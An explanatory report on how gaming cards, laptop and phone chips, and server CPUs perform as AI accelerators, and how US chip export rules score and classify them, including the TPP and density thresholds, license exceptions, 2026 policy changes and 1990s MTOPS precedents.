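# Consumer, mobile and general-purpose processors as AI accelerators, and what they mean for chip export controls

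## What AI chips do and why some are restricted

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, built to do the matrix multiplications that dominate machine learning. The best known are the data center GPUs (graphics processing units) that Nvidia, an American chip designer, sells to cloud companies and AI laboratories. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to export the fastest ones to China. Smaller versions of the same circuits are now built into gaming graphics cards, server processors, laptops and phones, and companies may sell many of those products abroad freely or under lighter conditions. These sales undercut the restrictions to the extent that the ordinary chips can do AI work, which depends on a few physical properties of processors and their memory.

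### Neural networks as matrix multiplication

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. To compute one output, the processor multiplies every input by its own weight and adds up the products:

y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + … + w₁ₙxₙ

The weights of a layer form a grid, or matrix, with one row for each output, so computing all the outputs means multiplying the matrix by a list of numbers, called a vector. When the network handles many inputs together, their vectors form a second matrix, and the computation multiplies the two matrices. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs about 64 billion operations per token. Training, which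 sets the weights from data, takes about three times as many operations per token, because the program must also work out how each weight contributed to the error. Running the finished model is called inference.

The outputs in a layer don't depend on each other, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason GPUs, which engineers first designed to color many pixels in parallel, suit AI better than general-purpose processors do. A matrix unit does even more at once by multiplying small blocks of numbers in a single step. Nvidia's first matrix unit, the tensor core of 2017, could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle, compared with one for an ordinary GPU core.

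### Low-precision numbers and quantization

Scientific programs commonly store each number in 64 bits, but neural networks can work with far fewer. Most developers publish their models at 16 bits per weight, and recent chips also handle 8-bit and 4-bit formats, although a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Converting a model to one of these smaller formats is called quantization. Typically, the software divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale factor for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest value the format allows. Nvidia compares quantization to file compression in its white paper on the RTX Blackwell gaming cards.

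Shorter numbers save memory. A 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB at 16 bits, 32 GB at 8 bits and about 16 GB at 4 bits. They also save time, since circuits for short numbers are smaller and more of them fit on a chip. The GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, peaks at 419 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 838 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 1,676 trillion on 4-bit numbers. (The US export rules allow for this trade by multiplying a chip's rate by the bit length.)

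Peak figures depend on how the chip is used. The headline number on Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page is 3,352 trillion operations per second, which assumes that two of every four weights are zero so that the hardware can skip them. The card's 16-bit rate halves to 209.5 trillion when it keeps running totals at 32 bits, as training programs usually require.

Rounding loses information, and how much this harms a model depends on the model and the method. Nvidia claims virtually no loss of quality at 4 bits with its own conversion tools, but it is assessing its own product. The memory savings are easier to check. By Nvidia's figures, an image generator from Black Forest Labs needs over 23 GB of memory at 16 bits and under 10 GB at 4 bits, so it can fit on much cheaper cards.

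### Four quantities, and how training and inference weigh them

Four properties largely determine how useful a chip is for AI. Arithmetic rate is the number of operations per second at a given precision. Memory capacity limits the size of the model that fits. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from its memory, and it matters because the model's weights sit in separate memory chips and must move to the arithmetic units before each use. Interconnect, meaning the links that carry data between processors, matters when a job needs more than one chip.

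The arithmetic speed of chips has improved much faster than their memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Many chips can now do arithmetic faster than their memory can supply the data, and whether this matters depends on the job.

Training makes good use of a chip's arithmetic capacity because it processes thousands of tokens together, so each weight read from memory is used in thousands of multiplications. Training also needs a lot of memory. In a common setup, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and twelve for a high-precision copy and some running averages. The 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs 512 GB, or 32 times the size of its 4-bit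 version, not counting intermediate results. Rubin, Nvidia's newest data center GPU, has 288 GB. Developers therefore split training across many chips, thousands for the largest models, and the chips must exchange results at every step. If the interconnect is slow, the chips sit idle while they wait for each other's results.

Language model inference has two phases with different needs. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt at once. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares this phase to training, since it runs in parallel and arithmetic usually limits it. In the decode phase, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For every token, the processor must reread all the weights and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so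 far (*Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*, 2026). It uses each weight only once per read, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle, a problem discussed throughout the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill for Qwen3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights.

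A company that serves many users can reduce the problem by grouping their requests into a batch, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. In the simulations of *SPAD* (2025), a hardware design study, large batches made decode speed depend more on arithmetic rate again, though the size of the caches and the need for quick replies keep such batches rare. Someone running a model on a personal computer has a batch of one. Data centers often run prefill and decode on separate machines, while a personal computer usually has to run both on the same hardware, according to *HyPAIC* (2026).

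### Four kinds of processor

Data center GPUs are strong in all four quantities. Researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips around 2010 to 2012, and Nvidia has since redesigned its server line for the task. Its Rubin GPUs went into production in 2026, and the first shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Each GPU performs 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It has 288 GB of HBM (high bandwidth memory), which is fast and expensive. To make HBM, manufacturers stack memory chips, and the stacks sit right beside the processor on a very wide connection. Nvidia's own link, NVLink, moves 3 terabytes per second to and from each GPU and joins 72 of them in a rack.

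A consumer GPU is a graphics card for a gaming PC. The RTX 5090 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In conference slides, Nvidia (2025) presented the gaming and data center versions of Blackwell as the same architecture with different optimizations. Games use the card's matrix units, called tensor cores, to sharpen images and generate extra frames. The number of tensor cores is a poor guide to a chip's speed. The RTX 5090 has 680, and Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* lists 896 for Rubin, but Rubin's 16-bit rate is about 19 times as high. The RTX 5090 also has only 32 GB of GDDR7, a cheaper and slower kind of memory, and no NVLink. It may stay at the top of the range for some time, since Ahmed's (2026) *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* reports a leaker's claim that its successor is more than a year away.

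CPUs (central processing units) run a computer's operating system and ordinary programs. A CPU has a modest number of complex cores, each able to follow its own branching sequence of instructions. This flexibility takes up silicon that a GPU devotes to arithmetic, but Intel has built a matrix unit called AMX into its Xeon server CPUs since 2023. Server CPUs are strongest in memory. Vera, the CPU that Nvidia pairs with Rubin, has 88 cores and up to 1.5 terabytes of memory, five times what a Rubin GPU holds. It reads that memory at up to 1.2 terabytes per second, about two thirds of the gaming card's bandwidth.

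An NPU (neural processing unit) is a block inside a phone or laptop chip that runs AI models at low power, for jobs such as recognizing speech or improving photographs. It does little besides low-precision matrix arithmetic, and it normally shares memory with the rest of the chip. Apple's M5 Max laptop chip has a 16-core NPU, called the Neural Engine, and a further matrix unit in each GPU core (Popular Science, *10 things to know about Apple’s new M5 Pro and M5 Max*). According to Apple (2026), those additions and faster memory give the chip more than four times the previous generation's peak GPU computing power for AI. Anyone who buys the chip gets these matrix units, even if they never run a neural network.

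### The speed limit on generating text

Since decode reads all the weights for every token, memory bandwidth puts a ceiling on how fast a model can write for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Generating each token with the 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits requires reading about 16 GB from memory. Nvidia's current specifications list Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second (a preliminary datasheet in June 2026 listed 22), and its white paper lists the RTX 5090's as 1.792 terabytes per second. The M5 Max reaches 614 gigabytes per second, according to HotHardware's *Apple Unveils MacBook Pro With M5 Pro And M5 Max*. For the phone, the table uses Ma and Patterson's ballpark figure for one module of LPDDR5, the low-power memory common in phones; newer phone memory is somewhat faster.

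| Processor | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin data center GPU | 288 GB | 19,200 GB/s | 1,200 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 112 tokens/s |
| M5 Max laptop chip | up to 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 38 tokens/s |
| Phone with LPDDR5 | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 tokens/s |

Actual speeds are lower, because the processor must also read the cache and never achieves its full bandwidth. The phone's figure is hypothetical, since the weights alone would fill its memory. Phones run much smaller models. An adult reads about four words per second, so the laptop and the gaming card can still generate text faster than a person can read it.

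The ceiling on generation speed also depends on the model's design and how it generates text. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each token, so the chip reads far fewer bytes per token than the model's full size suggests. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, which can yield more than one token each time the large model's weights are read.

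At 112 tokens per second, the RTX 5090 performs about 7 trillion operations per second, less than 0.5% of its 4-bit peak. A limit on arithmetic rate alone would therefore have to be extremely tight before a single user noticed it. The Rubin data center GPU has a much larger advantage when serving many users at once, because it has 272 GB left for their caches after loading the model, while the RTX 5090 has 16 GB.

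### The controls of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, announced its first broad restrictions on AI chips on October 7, 2022. It added advanced computing chips and computers containing them to the US control list, and required licenses for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. The rules also restricted the equipment that China needs to make advanced chips itself.

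BIS gave mainly military reasons. In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the agency accused China of using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction and autonomous military systems, speed up military planning, and commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and its surveillance of its own citizens. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS issues interim final rule to implement additional export controls* (2022), BIS was also concerned that China was rapidly developing exascale supercomputers, which can perform a billion billion operations per second.

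At a public briefing six days later, BIS described a broader aim. It tied the rules to a recent speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, who wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to Arnold & Porter's *US government expands export controls* (2022). Ordinary chips threaten these aims in different ways. A buyer would have to gather and link enormous numbers of them to challenge an American lead in training the largest models, but one gaming card might be enough to put a capable model to a particular military use.

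Governments restrict chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) observes that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count and that come from a handful of suppliers. The paper uses "AI chips" to mean high-end data center products, and it advises governments not to regulate small-scale computing. That advice assumes that governments can separate specialized chips from ordinary ones. The two still differ in memory and interconnect, but ordinary chips now do the same arithmetic, which raises the question of whether restricting only specialized chips can work.

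## How US export rules decide which chips are controlled

Before a company ships a chip from the United States, it must check whether the chip is on the Commerce Control List, which lists goods that may need an export license. Advanced AI chips have their own entry, 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them have another, 4A090. Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends on two scores that anyone can calculate from published specifications, and on whether its maker designs or markets it for data centers. The destination and the buyer then determine whether the sale needs a license. The same rules cover most advanced chips made by foundries in Taiwan and elsewhere, because those foundries use American technology.

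### The 2022 limits on arithmetic and link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created both entries in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). At that time, a chip fell under 3A090 only if it reached two limits. The first was an arithmetic score of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The second was a transfer rate of 600 GB/s to and from other chips, counting both directions and excluding traffic to memory. These limits suited the training of large models, which needs both fast arithmetic and fast links between chips. Nvidia's A100, its leading data center GPU of 2020, met both limits, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s.

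Since the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, one for arithmetic rate and one for link speed, a maker could escape it by lowering either. Nvidia soon offered its Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with links slowed to 400 GB/s, and later the H800, a similar variant of the H100. The slower links cost buyers some speed when they spread a training job across many chips, but each chip did arithmetic as fast as the original. A year after issuing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) acknowledged that chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability."

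Companies complained that the arithmetic score relied on counting "operations", a term the industry had no agreed definition for, so two exporters could score the same chip differently. BIS considered writing a practitioner's guide, then decided with its technical advisory committee to replace the formula. Its October 2023 rule redefined the arithmetic score, added a second score for chips that pack a lot of arithmetic into a small area, and removed link speed from the test. In one reply in the rule's preamble, BIS says it kept the link parameter, but the new text of 3A090 contains no such limit, and Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) also lists it as removed.

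Removing the link-speed test had a large effect on gaming cards. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, released in the same month as the first rule, already exceeded the arithmetic threshold of 4,800. Its slow links had kept it outside the controls, so the change brought it under them.

### Total processing performance

The new arithmetic score is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

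MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because chipmakers conventionally count each step as two operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the rate on a datasheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

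Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak operations rate multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which cancels out the speed a chip gains from shorter numbers. The RTX 5090's peak rates at 16, 8 and 4 bits all give a TPP of 6,704. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the exporter has to use the highest value.

The technical notes to 3A090 also require exporters to use the theoretical peak rate, which BIS takes to be the highest rate the manufacturer claims, and to add up all the processing units on the chip. The rate must be for ordinary "dense" matrices, so exporters have to halve any figure that assumes half the weights are zero.

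The bit length used to calculate TPP is that of the numbers being multiplied, and the precision of the running total does not affect the score. This raises the scores of gaming cards relative to their usefulness for training. With the 32-bit running totals usual in training, the RTX 5090's 16-bit rate is equivalent to a TPP of only about 3,350, while the H100 keeps its full rate. The H100's TPP is 2.4 times that of the RTX 5090, but it is about 4.7 times as fast at this kind of training arithmetic.

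### Performance density and the thresholds

A limit on TPP alone would leave an obvious way around. Suppose a data center chip has a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 810 square millimeters, close to the largest that manufacturers can print in one piece. The maker could divide the design into three chips of 270 square millimeters, each with a TPP of 1,600. Every chip would be far below the limit, and a buyer could order three times as many. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent the workaround of "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips." It therefore added a second score:

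performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area. These transistors have three-dimensional structures, such as fins, and chipmakers have used them in advanced processes for about a decade. A maker therefore can't lower a chip's density by adding a cheap die with older, planar transistors. In the example, the large chip and the three small ones all have a density of 5.93, just above the strictest threshold.

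A chip belongs in one of two classes if it meets both conditions in any row of this table. Paragraph .a takes precedence.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

BIS intended paragraph .a for the most powerful data center chips. Paragraph .b covers weaker chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. A chip with a TPP under 1,600 falls under neither paragraph, however dense it is. Above that level, a data center chip can avoid both paragraphs only if it is large for its speed. With a TPP of 2,000, for example, it would need more than 625 square millimeters of advanced silicon. Such chips can still be made, but the density rule makes them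 expensive to produce.

In December 2024, BIS extended 3A090 to high-bandwidth memory by adding paragraph .c (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). In January 2025, it told foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under paragraph .a. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to overcome that presumption, which involve approved or authorized chip designers and approved packaging companies. The presumption helps stop Chinese firms from ordering powerful chips under false descriptions.

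### Chips "designed or marketed" for data centers

If the density threshold applied to every processor, it would restrict a large part of the gaming market, because many gaming chips are small, recent and fast, with densities well above 5.92. Note 2 to 3A090 exempts most of them. It excludes any chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

Two Nvidia products built on the same chip design, the AD104, show the effect of this note. The L4, a server card, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, which puts it in paragraph .a. The GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, is higher on both measures, with a TPP of about 2,570 and a density of 8.7, but 3A090 does not cover it.

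BIS said it exempted such products to ensure that the new thresholds would "not increasingly control certain non-datacenter ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). The thresholds are fixed while consumer chips improve every generation, so without an exemption they would cover more household goods each year. Replying to companies worried about trade with China, the agency said it generally aimed to restrict what national security requires "while not impairing trade for civil applications." One industry commenter had argued that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it "restricts companies from selling consumer technologies worldwide."

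These reasons assume that consumer chips contribute little to training large models, which was BIS's main concern. The agency asked the public how to exclude more chips that "would not raise concerns for use in training large-scale AI systems." It paid much less attention to inference, although a single gaming card can run a capable model for one user.

The rule does not define "designed or marketed," and BIS asked for suggestions on how to make the phrase more specific. The maker controls much of the evidence, since it chooses the card's shape, cooling, warranty and brochure wording. The exemption depends on how the maker designed and marketed the card, so a buyer who later puts it in a server does not change its classification. BIS has separate controls on uses, but these depend on what the exporter knows. For example, an exporter needs a license for goods it knows will go into a Chinese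 supercomputer.

Computers follow the classification of their chips. A commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian machines that happen to contain a single 3A090 chip, and the agency refused because buyers could use finished products to get around the chip controls. Conversely, a chip that Note 2 exempts does not bring a computer into 4A090. Both entries score one chip at a time. Eight exempt gaming cards with a TPP of 4,750 each would have a combined TPP of 38,000, 2.4 times that of an H100, and the server containing them would still be outside 4A090. (An older entry, 4A003, does add up the processors in a computer, but it uses a different formula that counts 64-bit arithmetic, at which gaming cards are slow.)

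### Consumer chips above 4,800

The exemption ends at a TPP of 4,800. A gaming card at or above that level falls under 3A090.a, but it is eligible for license exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). BIS introduced NAC under a heading that referred to "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities". The weaker data center chips in 3A090.b are also eligible, but data center chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100, are not.

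To ship to China under the NAC license exception, an exporter must notify BIS before the first shipment and have a written purchase order, except for commercial samples. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notice. If they object, the exporter cannot use the exception. Otherwise, the exporter receives a confirmation number to include in its customs filing, and later shipments under the same order need no new notice. The exception never covers military buyers or uses. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year, compared with 200 license applications from the rule's other changes.

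In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) split the exception in two. Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) still covers cases that require notice, and a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers those that don't, such as resale within China. NAC also covers sales to companies with headquarters in China "wherever located", according to BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) excludes embargoed and sanctioned countries such as Russia, Iran and Cuba from both exceptions.

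After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed a slower RTX 4090 for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700, instead of relying on this route for its best gaming cards. It did the same with the RTX 5090 in 2025. A card below the threshold needs no notice, and the government can't hold up an order for it.

Chips that Note 2 exempts usually fall under a much less restrictive entry, 3A991.p. It covers any chip that performs at least 8 trillion operations per second, regardless of bit length, or that has links of at least 150 GB/s. Recent phone and laptop processors easily exceed the operations threshold, as do gaming cards. Exporters normally need no license to sell such chips to civilian buyers in China, but they do need one for a few heavily sanctioned countries. The 2023 rule made the entry eligible for license exception CCD, which lets companies send consumer communications devices, such as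 phones and personal computers, to countries such as Cuba. BIS reasoned that the items in this entry were "low-level items", in line with other goods that already qualified.

### Scoring four Nvidia chips

The table applies the formulas to Nvidia's published specifications, with the headline rates halved to get the dense rates. The H100 figures are for the server-module version, which is faster than the plug-in card.

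| Chip | Headline rate (trillion operations/s) | Dense rate × bit length | TPP | Die area | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3,958 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 750 mm² | 8.9 |
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 609 mm² | 8.7 |
| RTX 5090 D | 2,375 | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 750 mm² | 6.3 |

The H100 is a data center chip with more than three times the 4,800 TPP needed for paragraph .a, so an exporter needs a license to send it to China. The RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 also exceed 4,800 TPP and fall under paragraph .a, but they are eligible for NAC because they are gaming products.

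The RTX 5090 D, the Chinese version of the RTX 5090, can be sold freely only because its TPP is 1% below the 3A090 limit and it is a gaming product. Nvidia kept the RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory and its number of cores but cut the speed of its matrix arithmetic by about 29%. If Nvidia marketed the card for data centers, its density of 6.3 would put it in paragraph .a.

Chipmakers can design a product to fall just below a control threshold because BIS chose a score that they can calculate in advance. The agency wanted "objective criteria", which let a company classify a chip without laboratory tests or a government ruling. But a small reduction in one number can move a product from the strictest class to no class at all.

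### What a peak arithmetic score leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip could calculate if data always arrived on time. It does not include memory capacity, memory bandwidth or the links between chips. The next table lists these alongside TPP for the H100, two related chips and the RTX 5090 D. The last column again assumes a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links, both directions | Ceiling for one user |
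|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 300 tokens/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 209 tokens/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 250 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 112 tokens/s |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although it has 76% more memory and reads it 43% faster. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, with the H100's die area, fast memory and full-speed links, but only 15% of its TPP. At the H20's density, paragraph .b covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, and the H20's is 2,368. Chips with a lower TPP are covered only if their density is at least 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. The H20 was therefore outside 3A090, even though it can generate text for a single user faster than an H100.

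The RTX 5090 D has twice the TPP of the H20, but the H20 is better for inference because it has three times the memory and more than twice the bandwidth. The RTX 5090 D is better for jobs that are limited by arithmetic speed and fit in 32 GB, such as processing long prompts with a small model, so no single number could rank the two chips correctly for every job.

The government eventually restricted the H20 outside the published thresholds. In April 2025, according to an Nvidia securities filing, officials told the company that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. That August, Nvidia released a second version of the RTX 5090 D with 24 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s and the same TPP as the first version.

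Links between chips matter most for training. The RTX 5090 D communicates through a PC's ordinary expansion slot, at about a seventh of the H100's link speed. BIS stopped using link speed to decide which chips to control, but in the 2023 rule it invited proposals for exempting chips with built-in limits on communication. Its example was a group of up to 256 accelerators that could exchange data freely with each other but at no more than 1 GB/s with the outside. Customers could train small and medium models on such a group but could not easily combine many groups to train a very large one.

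A chip's actual performance also depends on software. A chip comes near its peak only if programs keep its arithmetic units busy, and engineers need years to write and tune the necessary libraries. Two chips with equal TPP can therefore perform very differently if one has weaker software. GeForce cards have an advantage because they run the same CUDA programming platform as Nvidia's data center GPUs. A developer can often move a program from an H100 to a gaming card with few changes, provided the model fits in memory.

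### Case-by-case review since January 2026

Exporters need permission to ship chips classified in 3A090, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets separate policies on when to give it. From 2023, BIS reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review, effective January 15, 2026, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

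The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The MI325X is only just within the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's Rubin far exceeds both limits. Its 16-bit rate alone gives a TPP of 64,000, and its memory bandwidth is 19,200 GB/s.

Qualifying chips remain in the same control class, and BIS can still refuse any application. Among other conditions, the chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must screen its users, including remote users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States to confirm the chips' specifications.

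Only exports from the United States qualify for the new policy. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments directly to China from other countries, such as Taiwan, and for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. It expected the new policy to add about 100 applications a year.

This policy made memory bandwidth part of a published test for AI chips. Applicants must also report link bandwidth, the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip, and peak power consumption, but the rule sets no limits on these. The agency thus collects most of the information that TPP leaves out, but uses only the memory bandwidth part of it to decide which applications qualify.

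The RTX 5090 is also well below both limits. Based on its specifications alone, a seller could either give notice under NAC or apply for a license under the January policy. The H200 is not eligible for NAC, but a Chinese company could now obtain one under a license. It has 2.4 times the TPP of the RTX 5090 and more than four times the memory.

### What stands after November 2026

On November 19, 2026, a BIS interim rule on remote access to AI chips in foreign data centers took effect. The new data center control builds on the existing classes and applies to chips in 3A090 other than the memory in paragraph .c, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It measures large installations by adding up the TPP of their chips. The threshold is 12 million, which equals about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access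 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That figure is consistent with a TPP of 15,832 per H100.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the rule's main changes to the regulations. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that BIS never enforced. The rule also removes two license exceptions that belonged to that system, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance. The law firm lists no deletion of NAC and no change to the TPP and density thresholds, the exemption for consumer chips or the January review policy.

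All four therefore appear to remain in force, though the evidence for NAC is indirect. CustomsMobile's *Part 740—License Exceptions* shows that NAC was still in the regulations as revised in February 2026. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) directed exporters to the list of available exceptions, to which BIS had added NAC in 2023.

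Before November, companies needed licenses to send these chips to about 40 countries, and to firms headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. An RTX 5090 bound for a shop in Singapore now needs a license or an applicable exception because its TPP puts it in 3A090.a, while an RTX 5090 D needs neither. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and may still amend it.

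## Computer export limits of the 1990s and the home machines that passed them

The United States controlled computer exports by a calculated speed score long before it controlled AI chips. In the 1990s, companies needed licenses to sell computers above a set score to China, Russia and dozens of other countries, because the government wanted to keep powerful machines out of weapons programs. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit, and the government raised it almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002.

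### MTOPS and its thresholds

The Commerce Department began using the score, formally called composite theoretical performance, in 1991. It was measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like total processing performance (TPP) today, it was a peak figure that exporters could calculate without running a program. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes it as a measure of raw speed that did not show how fast a machine would run a particular program.

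The MTOPS score depended heavily on the processor's clock rate. Like TPP, it left out memory access time and the way processors were connected. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that government, industry and academic experts reviewed MTOPS in December 1997 and found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its score by a factor of two.

From 1996, the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licenses, while Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table lists the limits from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The first two limits applied to exports generally, and the rest to civilian buyers in Tier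 3.

| Date | License needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers in Tier 3 countries had a lower limit than civilian buyers. It was 2,000 MTOPS from 1996 and 6,500 from early 2000, until the August 2000 change gave both groups the same limit.

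Officials based the later limits on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, but the industry expected eight-processor computers scoring 26,000 to be widely available by early 2001. The government set the limit just above that score. The 2002 limit matched the score of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. By 2004, most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a license under the 1996 rules.

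Single processors had their own limit, which the government raised from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS in July 1999. William Reinsch, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Commerce Department (1999) announcement that lower limits could not work because the chips were in almost every computer. In January 2003 the government largely stopped controlling general-purpose processors by speed. After that, exporters needed a license to send the faster ones to countries the United States accused of supporting terrorism, or to military users in countries such as China and Russia.

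Some experts had wanted the limit to rise automatically. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and proposed tying them to an index, though the appendix did not represent the main panel's views. Defense officials opposed automatic increases in 1999 because they wanted people to judge how each change would affect security.

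### When a computer becomes too common to control

The Commerce and Defense departments paid for two studies of where the limit should be. The first, by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, tested the premises behind the controls. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, applied the same method three years later. Controls on fast computers made sense only if all three premises were true:

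- Some important military problems can't be solved well without such computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems.
- The computers have features that make it possible to control them.

By this reasoning, the limit has to be above the speed of computers that are too common to control and below the speed that important military work requires. If common computers become fast enough for that work, no limit can meet both conditions.

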